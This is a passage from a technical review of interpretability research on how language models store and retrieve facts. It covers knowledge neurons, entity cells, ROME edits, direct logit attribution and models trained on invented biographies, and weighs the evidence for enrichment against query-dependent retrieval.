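Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation for the prompt, and $P(\hat{w})$ is the probability of the right answer when the experimenters fix the neuron at $\hat{w}$. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the neuron rises from zero to its normal activation, and the integral adds up the effect of each small step. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps.

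Since the formula varies only one neuron, the exact value of the score is $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.50 normally and 0.42 when the neuron is set to zero, the neuron scores 0.08. The score therefore shares the weakness of zero ablation that Li and Janson describe.

For each prompt, the researchers kept the neurons whose scores were more than a fifth of the highest. They expected some of these to handle grammar or particular words, and reasoned that different ones would appear with different wordings, while the neurons for the fact would stay the same. So they repeated the search with about nine wordings per fact and kept only the neurons that appeared for most of them. This left an average of 4.13 of the model's 36,864 neurons per fact.

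The number of neurons found per fact is small partly because Dai and colleagues chose a small target. They first kept only neurons that appeared in at least 70% of the wordings, then adjusted this threshold for each relation until the average was two to five neurons per fact. This procedure would have returned a handful of neurons even if a fact depended on hundreds.

Setting the knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect in either test. The knowledge neurons clearly contribute to the answer, but it kept about 71% of its probability without them, more than one would expect if they stored the fact. The suppression test is also not fully independent evidence, because the researchers had selected the neurons by a score that measures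 nearly the same effect.

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by rewriting the output columns of these neurons. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they rewrote randomly chosen neurons.

### Neurons at the blank

Dai and colleagues scored only neurons at the masked token, where BERT predicts the answer. That position can draw on both the subject and the relation from the first layer onwards, so a neuron there can respond to "capital" and "Ireland" together. This makes the knowledge neuron thesis a version of query-dependent retrieval. Because they scored only that position, a neuron at "Ireland" could not have counted as a knowledge neuron, however many facts about Ireland it added to the residual stream.

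The researchers used sentences from the web to test what activates the neurons. Ireland's two knowledge neurons had an average activation of 5.77 at the blank in "___ is the capital and largest city of Ireland", but only 1.27 in a sentence that calls the missing city Ireland's most iconic destination. The sentences have the same subject and missing word, so the neurons don't respond merely to Ireland and Dublin appearing together.

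However, BERT may also be more confident of "Dublin" in the first sentence, and the neurons may respond to that confidence. Most knowledge neurons were in the top layers, so earlier layers could already have retrieved the answer, in which case the neurons would only strengthen it.

Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. In the toy query-dependent design, two facts would share no pair neurons. Some knowledge neurons seem to respond to the relation in general, or to the type of answer it calls for.

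### Athletes and their sports

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind, looked for lookup neurons at the subject's name instead. It studied how Pythia 2.8B, a left-to-right model, links about 1,500 athletes to baseball, basketball or American football.

A reduced model keeps only the components needed to identify an athlete's sport. For two-token names, the first two attention layers copy the first name to the surname's position, and the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 map the combined name to a sport. The reduced model named the right sport for 86% of athletes in a filtered set. Its only input is the two parts of the name, so it receives no information about the relation.

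After these layers, a linear classifier can predict the sport from the vector at the surname. It also works on athletes it was not fitted to, so the model represents the sport in the same format across athletes. By the test proposed earlier for whether a vector contains an attribute, this result favours enrichment. But it covers only one relation with three possible answers, which is an easier case than a company's chief executive.

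Nanda and colleagues then tried to explain how the five MLPs do this. The simplest hypothesis is that single neurons detect a full name, such as "Michael" followed by "Jordan", and write every known fact about the person at once. These neurons would work like the subject neuron in the toy enrichment design, except that several might act together for one athlete. Three experiments contradicted this hypothesis.

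In the first, the researchers cut the connections between the MLPs, so each could still influence later attention heads but not later MLPs. Performance fell substantially. The layers therefore build on one another's results rather than each looking up the fact separately.

The second experiment used nine facts about Michael Jordan, including his sport, the year he was drafted and his shirt number. The researchers replaced each neuron's value at "Jordan" with its average, one neuron at a time, and recorded the effect on every fact. The correlations between effects on different facts were very low, except for a moderate one between two facts whose answers are years. They would have been higher if the same neurons supplied all the facts.

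The neurons at "Jordan" fire the same way whichever question follows, so this result is consistent with enrichment in general. Different neurons can add different attributes, all before the question appears. If a neuron matters for only one relation, that is therefore not evidence that it responds to the relation. The experiment covers only one very famous athlete, and other neurons may partly compensate when one is missing.

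For the third experiment, they measured whether a neuron responds to the combination of two names more than to each name separately. With $E$ for the average activation,

$$\text{excess} = E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{Michael, other surname}) - E(\text{other first name, Jordan}) + E(\text{neither})$$

The excess is 1 for a neuron that fires fully for the combination of names and not at all otherwise, and 0 if the effects of the two names simply add. The neurons examined feed directly into a head that extracts the sport. The median neuron's own nonlinearity produced only about 23% of the excess. The rest was already in its input, so earlier layers had begun to combine the names.

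One neuron in layer 5 was easier to interpret. It fires more for baseball players than for other athletes, and its activation separates the two groups with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559, so most of the apparent damage comes from using zero instead of the average. The neuron represents an attribute that many players share rather than a single fact. It also fires for some unrelated text, such as "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

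#### The unexplained part

The researchers' second hypothesis was that the early MLPs scramble each full name into a distinctive code, as a hash function does in computing, and that later MLPs look the code up. Such a step would be useful because a neuron that only adds up evidence from first and last names separately, and fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, must also fire for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan.

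The strict version of this hypothesis failed because the sport was already partly readable in the layers that were supposed to only scramble. Readability improved fairly smoothly across the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The MLPs did break up most of the additive structure of the names, as scrambling would. The results fit a mixed version, in which scrambling and lookup overlap, but Nanda and colleagues found that version extremely hard to falsify. They describe their attempt to reverse-engineer the mechanism as mostly a failure.

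### Neurons for single people and places

Nanda and colleagues did not find a neuron that supplies everything about one athlete. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, report something closer to that in a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. They searched for "entity cells", neurons that respond consistently to one person or place across many prompts. Their templates put the relation first, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They ranked neurons at the last subject token by

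$$S = \frac{(\text{mean activation})^2}{\text{standard deviation of activation}}$$

after putting all neurons on a common scale. The score is high for a neuron that fires strongly and varies little between templates. For 99% of 200 popular entities, the top neuron was in the first six of 28 layers.

Here the causal mask allows the relation to influence the subject's vector, so a stable neuron is evidence that part of the subject's processing does not depend on the relation. The researchers selected the neurons for their stability, so these neurons aren't evidence about the rest of the vector.

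They next multiplied a neuron's activation by a negative number. With a factor of −3, the measure of recall for Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. The comparison with Trump is weaker than it looks, because the Obama neuron may be nearly inactive for Trump, in which case multiplying its activation by −3 changes almost nothing. For Obama, the multiplication may produce a value that never occurs in normal use, so part of the drop in recall may come from damage to the model's processing rather than missing information.

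The reverse experiment is more convincing. Yona and colleagues replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X an average entity's vector and switched on one neuron. They used 109 questions for which the model's top five predictions included the right answer when the name was present. The right answer returned to the top five in 63.3% of cases with the matching neuron switched on, compared with 1.8% with no neuron or another entity's neuron switched on. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which they say may have inflated the result.

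A neuron always writes a multiple of the same output column, whatever the question, and that column might contain many attributes of Obama or only identify him. Yona and colleagues favour the second reading because they found the same neuron for most misspellings and variants of Obama's name, and similar stability for an acronym and for a city's name in several languages. If the column only identifies him, the neurons are compatible with both accounts.

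The difference from the Michael Jordan result may come from the model or the method. Yona and colleagues found weaker and less consistent effects in the six other models they tested, and multiplying by −3 is a much harsher intervention than substituting an average value.

### Grammar in the same kind of neuron

All of this work assumes that a neuron that changes a factual answer is involved in storing the fact. Niu and colleagues tested this assumption by applying the method for finding knowledge neurons to grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses".

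The search in BERT found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". It found the plural neuron for every combination of a noun with a plural word, and the singular neuron for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". Both neurons were in the top layers, like those for facts, and the measures of how narrowly the search localised each phenomenon were in the same range for these words as for facts.

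Niu and colleagues conclude that the plural neuron reflects how often words occur together, not the grammatical rule. Suppressing it also lowered the probability of words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several", which would fit a neuron for grammatical number. But "scattered" became less likely too, and that word tends to occur with plural nouns without requiring them, since English allows "scattered rioting" as well as "scattered houses".

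Suppressing a neuron changed the probabilities but overturned at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues (2023) in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

#### Reversed statements and synonyms

Niu and colleagues also tested whether edits made with ROME extend to statements that mean the same thing as the edited statement or follow from it. ROME almost always succeeds on the edited statement itself, with success rates above 96% in GPT-2 XL and 100% in Llama 2 7B.

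One edit changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome. GPT-2 XL then completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy" and still connected Ottawa with Canada. Another edit changed who should treat a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, but the model still recommended a dentist when the prompt said "tooth pain" instead of "toothache". In both models, success rates were much lower on larger sets of reversed and synonymous statements than on the edited statements.

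The same happened with grammar. An edit that made the model follow "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" also made it write "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but it still used "are" after "The pilots". Causal traces of grammatical choices, and many traces of facts, didn't show the separate early and late sites that Meng and colleagues described.

#### Are these "token expression patterns"?

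Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge. Their grammar experiments do undermine the common view that finding a few neurons for a fact is evidence of a special store for facts. It is not evidence if the search returns a few neurons for almost any regularity in text.

The low success rates show that four or five neurons at the blank don't control the answer, but a fact could still depend on many more neurons, as Meng and colleagues assume.

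A model could store facts and still fail the reversal tests. ROME ties the new capital to the vector for Canada. If the model stores "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" as separate entries, an edit to one should leave the other unchanged. Both accounts would predict this for a memory that starts from the subject. The failure on "tooth pain" is more informative, because it suggests that the edited entry is tied to a particular wording rather than to a condition with several names. Entity cells that respond to several names for one person suggest the opposite, at least for famous people in one model.

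Much of the disagreement is about what counts as knowledge. Niu and colleagues require stored knowledge to hold across synonyms and reversals. A weaker standard is enough for explaining where "Apple" comes from after "Beats Music is owned by". Even if an MLP stores only an association between words, either the company alone or the company and the question together must trigger it.

### Different wordings, different neurons

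Dai and colleagues treated neurons that change with the wording as false positives. Chen and colleagues treat them as a finding. They ran the search on GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and measured how far the results agree for different wordings of one fact:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{neurons found under more than one wording}}{\text{neurons found under any wording}}$$

With a fixed cut-off, all three versions of the search classified as inconsistent 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 and 77% in Llama 3. The paper's claim that neurons depend on the query is based partly on these figures.

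They then erased the output weights of the neurons they had found. The table shows the results for inconsistent facts. The first number measures, from 0 to 1, how far the erasure carried over to other wordings. The number in brackets is the rise in perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Model | Neurons from one wording | Neurons from every wording | Neurons with high, stable scores across wordings |
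|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.09 (6%) | 0.60 (202%) | 0.40 (10%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.11 (3%) | 0.45 (150%) | 0.35 (6%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.04 (5%) | 0.40 (105%) | 0.30 (9%) |

Erasing the neurons identified from one wording of a fact had little effect on the other wordings. Erasing the neurons identified from all the wordings had more effect but badly damaged the model.

To test their claim that attention selects the neurons, Chen and colleagues weakened the strongest attention scores for a prompt. The prompt's knowledge neurons became less active, while randomly chosen neurons and those belonging to other wordings changed little. This shows that the knowledge neurons depend on what attention delivers, which is consistent with selection but doesn't establish it. Activation would also fall in any neuron whose input comes largely from other positions, including one that only strengthens an answer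 attention has already extracted.

### How much of this is noise?

All three versions of the search are variants of integrated gradients and could make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Each also uses a threshold to decide which neurons count. A neuron just above the threshold under one wording and just below it under another will look inconsistent even if its contribution hardly changes.

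Chen and colleagues tried to allow for errors by counting any neuron that appears under at least two wordings. This helps when the search misses a relevant neuron, but not when it adds irrelevant ones. Suppose a fact depends on the same four neurons under all eight of its wordings, and each search also returns ten irrelevant neurons that never recur. Only four of the 84 neurons found would recur, giving a consistency of about 0.05. The facts classified as inconsistent averaged between 0.03 and 0.07. Even those classified as consistent averaged only 0.14 to 0.30, so most of the neurons found for those facts did not recur either.

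Given what Niu and colleagues found, some neurons that raise the probability of the answer are probably irrelevant to the fact itself. For example, a neuron that prepares the model for a plural noun or a place name can raise that probability under one wording but not another.

Noise of this kind doesn't explain the first column of the table. If four stable neurons carried the fact, erasing all the neurons found with one wording would remove those four too, and should affect every wording. But the last column suggests that there is a stable core. Chen and colleagues chose these neurons by rewarding a high average score and penalising variation across wordings, and the effect of erasing them carried over to other wordings far better than the effect of erasing the neurons found with one wording. That would be surprising if each wording had its own neurons. However, their method used information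 from several wordings, while the search with one wording did not.

*One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) treats the same variation as measurement uncertainty. Its method estimates how much the scores vary across queries and languages and corrects for this before selecting neurons, but it doesn't test which view is right. A direct test would repeat the neuron search on one wording after a change that should not matter, such as putting a different neutral sentence before it. If the selected neurons changed as much as they do between wordings, most of the inconsistency would be noise.

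The neurons that this search finds depend partly on the wording, but Chen and colleagues have not yet shown that the model retrieves a fact from a different place each time the wording changes.

### Neurons for a relation

In BERT, facts with the same relation share knowledge neurons, which suggests that some neurons are tied to a relation rather than to a single fact. Dai and colleagues took the 20 neurons that occurred most often among the knowledge neurons for birthplaces and set their output columns to zero. Perplexity roughly doubled on birthplaces and rose by 1.1% on other relations.

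Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for such neurons in Llama 2 7B and 13B. For each of 12 relations, they ranked the MLP neurons by how well their output distinguishes prompts about that relation from prompts about others, then set the top 3,000 (about 0.4% of the MLP neurons in the 7B model) to zero. Accuracy fell for most relations, even on 50 facts about subjects not used in the search. Zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference.

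The effect extends to new subjects, so these neurons are not specific to single facts. Most of them were in the middle layers. They probably don't respond only to particular English words, since zeroing them also lowered accuracy on nearly all relations when Liu and colleagues translated the questions into five other languages.

Some relations share many neurons. The sets of 3,000 neurons for a person's father and a person's mother shared 2,053, though the two sets of prompts also shared many subjects. Neurons for different relations about companies also overlapped, as did those for a company's chief executive and those for companies in general. Some of the neurons may therefore detect the type of subject or promote a type of answer. In a few cases, zeroing one relation's neurons improved accuracy on another relation.

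No relation depends on a small, fixed set of neurons. Zeroing 50 neurons reduced accuracy on the constellations of stars from 80% to 50%, but about 20% of answers about people's occupations remained after zeroing 50,000. Liu and colleagues also examined 103 questions that the model still answered without the top 1,000 neurons but not without the top 3,000. Zeroing only the additional 2,000 changed the answer to 25 of them, so the model could answer most of these questions with either group zeroed, but not both. Given this redundancy, a search that returns only the strongest few neurons could easily pick different ones from prompt to prompt.

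Neurons of this kind are compatible with both accounts. They could help select an attribute that enrichment has already added to the subject's vector, or they could supply the relation to a later, query-dependent lookup. Deciding between the two requires knowing at which position the neurons act, but Liu and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens of the prompt. In one of their prompts, "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:", the important activity could be at "CEO", where the relation first appears, at "NVIDIA", where it could shape what the model retrieves about the company, or at the end, where the model produces the name.

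## What attention heads and MLPs write at the final position

Attention heads and MLPs at the final position write directly into the vector from which the model predicts the next token, whereas those at the subject's position can influence the answer only through later components. Researchers can therefore calculate which tokens a final-position component directly promotes, and check whether it promotes the right answer more than the subject's other attributes and other answers of the same type.

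### Direct logit attribution

Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. A logit is a token's score before the softmax, the product of the final vector and the token's row of the output matrix, $u_w$ for token $w$. Since the final vector is a sum, multiplying a single component's output $z$ by the same row gives that component's push towards the token:

$$\text{push}(z, w) = u_w \cdot z$$

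The logit is the sum of the contributions from all the components and the initial embedding. The model also normalises the final vector before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, and researchers usually treat this normalisation as a fixed scaling factor.

A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to. Chughtai and colleagues use this to split its push by source. If $i$ is the final position, the part that comes from position $c$ is

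$$A_{ic}\; u_w \cdot (W_{VO}\, x_c)$$

In "Beats Music is owned by", this separates what a head takes from "Music" from what it takes from "owned".

The method measures only direct effects. It therefore attributes nothing to an MLP at "Music", however much the heads depend on its output, and it counts a component's full contribution even if a later component cancels it. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found such cancellation in GPT-2 small, where the last layer suppresses correct answers. When they counteracted this, the probability of the right capital city rose from 5.5% to 25.9%.

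### Four mechanisms that add up

Chughtai and colleagues applied the method to 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia 2.8B. For each prompt, they tracked the right answer, other attributes of the subject, and other possible answers to the question. For "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", these would include Italy, Rome and Spain, respectively.

Chughtai and colleagues sorted the heads by which tokens their push towards the right answer comes from. Subject heads get more than ten times as much of it from the subject's tokens as from the relation's, and for relation heads the ratio is reversed. All other heads are mixed. They acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

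Subject heads promote the same attributes whatever the question. One promotes "USA" for Michael Jordan, "Italy" for the Colosseum and "India" for the Taj Mahal. Relation heads promote many answers of the requested type, mostly regardless of the subject. For "England has the capital city of", the strongest relation head promotes London, Paris, Delhi and Dublin. Exchanging the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes did not, on average, make the model worse at naming their sports. Mixed heads use both the subject and the relation, and tend to favour the right answer.

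MLPs at the final position behave like relation heads. When the prompt asks for the country of the Eiffel Tower, their combined output promotes Niger most strongly, followed by "Burk", the beginning of Burkina Faso. France is not among the top 50 tokens. The model as a whole still ranks France first, followed by Belgium, which is the wrong country, and Paris, which is the tower's city.

Some made-up numbers show how components can produce an answer that none of them ranks first:

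| Component | Apple | music | Google | Sony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2.0 | **3.0** | 0 | 0 |
| Relation head | 1.5 | 0 | **2.5** | 1.5 |
| Mixed head | 1.5 | **2.5** | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| MLPs | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | **2.0** |
| Sum | **6.5** | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

If these were the only four tokens, the softmax would give Apple a probability of 60%. Removing the subject head would make Google the answer, and removing either the relation head or the MLPs would make "music" the answer.

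#### How much each mechanism contributes

Across the dataset, subject heads supply 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares exclude several components that suppress the logit, and they measure it relative to the average token in the vocabulary, not relative to rival answers. A component that raises every country's logit equally gets a large share without helping the model choose France over Belgium. More than half of the logit comes from components that do little to distinguish the right answer from others of its type.

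Chughtai and colleagues also removed each mechanism's direct path to the output but left its other effects in place, because models often compensate when a component is removed entirely. The table shows how much the loss, a measure of prediction error, rose for four of the relations.

| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
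| Is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Has the capital city of | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

Each mechanism matters for some relations, but how much it matters varies widely. The subject heads are barely needed for predicting athletes' sports, probably because mixed heads also extract the sport from the athlete's name. A large increase in loss after removing a component doesn't show that the component supplies the correct answer. For example, removing the relation heads can make the model rank "Rome" above "Italy" as the Colosseum's country, even though those heads carry no information about the Colosseum.

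### What addition does to the two accounts

In the additive mechanism, the relation only raises the scores of a whole category of answers. It does not select an attribute from the subject's vector or help trigger a lookup.

This makes some of the experiments meant to separate the two accounts less decisive. If deleting the MLPs at the final position destroys the answer, that would normally support query-dependent retrieval. But in the made-up example, deleting them destroys the answer even though they hold no information about Beats Music.

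The model must still link Beats Music to Apple somewhere, and in the example that link shows up in the outputs of the subject head and the mixed head. These heads could be reading "Apple" from an enriched vector, or their own weights could map the company to its owner. Direct logit attribution can't distinguish the two because it starts from a head's output. Chughtai and colleagues rely on earlier work for the account of enrichment and study what happens afterwards.

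They also found little sign of selection through attention. Only a handful of subject heads attended more to the subject when the question was about their kind of attribute, and all of these heads handled country-related facts. Niwa and colleagues found much more of this selection in newer and larger models, so the additive account may describe Pythia 2.8B better than it describes those models.

Splitting a head's output by source token can attribute a contribution to the relation when part of it comes from the subject. In Pythia-6.9B, one head attends only to the relation's words, yet it promotes basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the relation's words from attending to the subject, the head stopped favoring each player's sport. Information about the player had apparently reached the word "sport" before the head read from it.

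### When a country turns into its capital

The best-known evidence for lookup at the final position comes from GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave the model one worked example and then asked it for a country's capital. They used vocabulary projection to find the top-ranked token at the final position after each layer. When they asked about Poland, the top token was "Poland" in the layers before layer 19 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on.

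The MLP in layer 19 turned the country into its capital. Merullo and colleagues describe this as applying a function to an argument, the country, which attention supplies.

To test this, they saved the MLP output that had produced "Warsaw" in the Poland prompt and inserted it into prompts that had nothing to do with capitals. One such prompt repeats "table mug free China", so the model would normally predict "China" next. When the saved vector replaced the MLP outputs in the last six layers, the model predicted "Beijing" instead.

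Across all countries and territories, the right capital came first in 21.3% of cases, and its typical rank improved from about 10th to about 3rd. In about 37% of cases, the vector had no real effect. The same procedure gave only weak results for capitals in GPT-J.

#### Is this a lookup?

The vector also works for China, so it can't be a stored link between Poland and Warsaw. It resembles the offsets that Mikolov and colleagues found in word2vec, an early method for representing words as vectors, where the step from "man" to "woman" is similar to the step from "king" to "queen". If the step from country to capital is similar for all countries, adding one vector is enough to get from any country to its capital. The pairing of China with Beijing must then come from how the model arranges the vectors for countries and cities, or from something already in the state for "China".

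The reported ranks support the second possibility. Before the researchers added the vector, the right capital already ranked about 10th in a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, although nothing in the prompt suggested a capital. The state that predicted "China" was apparently already close to predicting "Beijing". A vector that lowers countries and raises cities in general could then move the capital to first place, much like the MLPs in Pythia or the constant in the linear maps that Rohweder and colleagues analyzed.

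*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) reports that word2vec-style arithmetic works only in a part of the state that represents meaning, because much of the rest encodes things like spelling. This may be one reason why adding a whole MLP output only sometimes works.

#### How the country gets there

Lv and colleagues traced the process in more detail in the 12-layer GPT-2 small. They used 15 countries and 15 wordings, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", with no worked examples in the prompts. Two heads carry most of the signal for the country's name to the final position. The more they attend to the country, the more strongly their output points towards its name, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90.

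The capital first overtakes the country after the MLP in layer 10. However, when Lv and colleagues projected that MLP's output onto the vocabulary, neither the country nor the capital had any noticeable probability. The output changes the balance between the two tokens without strongly resembling either. The researchers therefore warn against relying on vocabulary projection to interpret the outputs of single components.

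They instead approximated the MLP's output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant vector. Within the plane defined by the output vectors for a country and its capital, the constant points roughly from the country to the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946, where 1 means the same direction. This is weaker evidence than the number suggests, because a random direction in a plane would match this closely about one time in ten, and the measure doesn't reflect how much of the constant lies outside the plane. The cosine similarity for the complete MLP output was only 0.361. For products and their developers, the constant's was 0.635.

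More importantly, the constant is the same for every country in the dataset, so it can represent the step from countries to capitals but not the particular capital, such as "Paris" for France or "Tokyo" for Japan. The result can therefore be interpreted in the same two ways as the GPT-2 Medium result.

One of the two heads offers better evidence of a lookup. Its $W_{VO}$ matrix maps the vector at the country to several tokens, including the right capital. The matrix still produces some capitals when given only the country's initial embedding, before any layer has enriched it. At least some links between countries and capitals therefore seem to be in the head's weights, as Geva and colleagues found for other facts. The head is mainly active in prompts about countries and inactive in those about products. This fits a lookup that depends on the type of query, though a head that responds to any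 country would behave the same way.

### Neurons that push for the answer

A single MLP output can combine contributions from neurons with very different effects. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, looked for the individual neurons that most increase the probability of the right answer. The amount a neuron adds to one token's score is not enough to identify them, because the softmax depends on differences between scores. Adding 3, 1, 1 and 1 to the scores of four tokens gives the same probabilities as adding 6, 4, 4 and 4.

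Their measure therefore compares the answer's probability with and without the neuron's contribution $z$. If $x$ is the state before it,

$$\text{importance}(z) = \log p(w \mid x + z) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

They applied it to questions whose answers are languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. Setting the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons to zero lowered the right answer's average probability from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT-2 large and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama 7B. Zeroing neurons chosen by a measure similar to direct logit attribution lowered it almost as much, to 3.6% and 10.8%.

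Yu and Ananiadou find that the important neurons that directly promote the answer are all in deep layers, in both attention heads and MLPs. They call these "value neurons" and conclude that both attention heads and MLPs store knowledge. They also searched for the "query neurons" that activate the value neurons. The value neurons in deep MLPs depend mostly on attention in the middle and deep layers, which in turn depends mostly on MLP neurons in the shallow and middle layers.

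This chain is compatible both with enrichment followed by extraction, where the deep MLPs strengthen an answer that attention has delivered, and with a late lookup. The importance score doesn't distinguish between the two, because a neuron that promotes all capitals can make "Paris" more probable by lowering the share of words that aren't capitals. Testing whether a neuron stores the fact would require checking whether it raises the probability of "Paris" relative to "London" when the question is about France, and does the reverse when it is about England.

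### Prompts, relations or methods?

The difference between addition and function application is probably not a result of the prompt format. Lv and colleagues compared prompts with zero, one and two worked examples and found mostly the same influential heads in GPT-2 small. With examples, the country and capital emerged one layer earlier, and the model favored city names more strongly. When the subject came first, as in "France's capital is", the same two heads remained important, and the constant in layer 10 pointed in nearly the same direction. The country's probability in layer 9 fell from as much as 50% to 5%, but worked examples removed this difference.

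Merullo and colleagues saw the country-to-capital pattern only for relations that pair each subject with one answer and each answer with one subject. For a country's official language, a person's nationality and the kind of animal something is, the subject's name never became the top-ranked token before the answer did. They suggest, but did not test, that when a model can't enrich the subject earlier, it may copy the bare subject to the final position and apply the function there.

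By contrast, most of the relations in the Pythia study give many subjects the same answer, such as the sport an athlete plays or the country a building is in. Chughtai and colleagues also largely limited the study to facts whose answers form familiar categories, where making every answer in the category more likely is a plausible strategy. That strategy would help much less with a question about a company's chief executive, because the category would include almost every personal name.

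The relation can't be the whole explanation, however, because both groups studied capitals. In Pythia, the MLPs promoted Budapest, Oslo and Birmingham when the prompt was about England's capital. GPT-2's MLPs may do something similar that the published tests would not detect. Merullo and Lv tracked two tokens, the country and its capital, and recorded when one overtook the other. An MLP that lowers countries and raises all cities would produce the same crossover as one that retrieves Warsaw for Poland. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the right answer with other answers of the same type, as Chughtai and colleagues did.

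The choice of method therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement. The models differ too, and nobody has run the same comparison on all of them. Chughtai and colleagues also leave some exceptions in Pythia unexplained. For some relations, changing the subject behind the final-position MLPs affected the answer indirectly, through later components. The MLP experts that Lu and colleagues traced in Qwen3 also carried information about individual facts at the final position.

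### Relation signals and feature graphs in newer models

Popovič and Färber trained a classifier to identify relations in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. It was less accurate, at 75% to 87%, when it received the full attention state instead of separate head outputs. Adding the head outputs together apparently makes some of the information about the relation harder to read.

With 16 relations instead of five, the results varied greatly between relations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored 99% for the constellation a star belongs to but 40% for "part of", on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. It was more precise for relations with fewer possible answers and for those whose signal was concentrated in fewer heads. This would be consistent with heads promoting a limited category of answers, but the classifier doesn't show what the heads promote. Popovič and Färber stress that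 their attributions explain the classifier's decision, not the model's computation.

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions*, describe a stage in which models retrieve several candidate answers and then rerank them. They attribute errors mainly to this stage and conclude that models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to select the most accurate piece. Fine-tuning the modules responsible greatly improved accuracy. Summing partial contributions could produce such errors when the subject's strongest association outweighs what the question adds.

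In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examine how such contributions combine in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximate the model's MLPs with a larger set of features, units that tend to respond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influence one another and the answer. When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas and features that promote capitals both feed into features that promote "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with those for California changes the answer to "Sacramento".

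This looks more like query-dependent retrieval than anything in the Pythia study, because the features for "Austin" receive both the place and the type of question as input. But they work like the pair neuron in the toy design only if neither input alone can activate them, and having two inputs doesn't guarantee that. The graphs also treat the attention weights as fixed, so they don't show how the question affects what information the heads move from the subject.

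## Models trained on artificial facts, and theory

Unlike researchers who study existing models such as GPT-J or Llama, those who train a model on invented facts control every sentence it learns from. They can change the text while keeping the facts and the architecture the same, and check whether the model stores the facts differently.

### Biographies of people who don't exist

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography has six sentences, which give the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. In the basic version, each person has one biography, the sentences always come in this order, and the name appears only once, at the start.

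Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters on these texts until it predicted the first token of more than 99% of the attributes. They then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people. When they asked it the same questions about the other half, it got 9.7% right. A larger model that went through the biographies 1,350 times also failed. Both models had learned to answer questions, since they did so almost perfectly for the first half.

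Next, the researchers kept the facts the same but varied the text by giving each person several biographies in different words, shuffling the sentences, or both. They also trained linear classifiers to predict each attribute from the model's last-layer state at several points in a biography. The earliest point comes after the person's name and a few more words, such as "was born on". The last column of the table shows how often a classifier could predict the employer's first token at this point.

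| Biographies per person | Questions answered correctly | Employer readable at the earliest point |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 9.7% | 2% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% | 5.5% |
| One wording, shuffled five times | 70% | 97% |
| Five wordings, shuffled | 96.6% | 99.9% |

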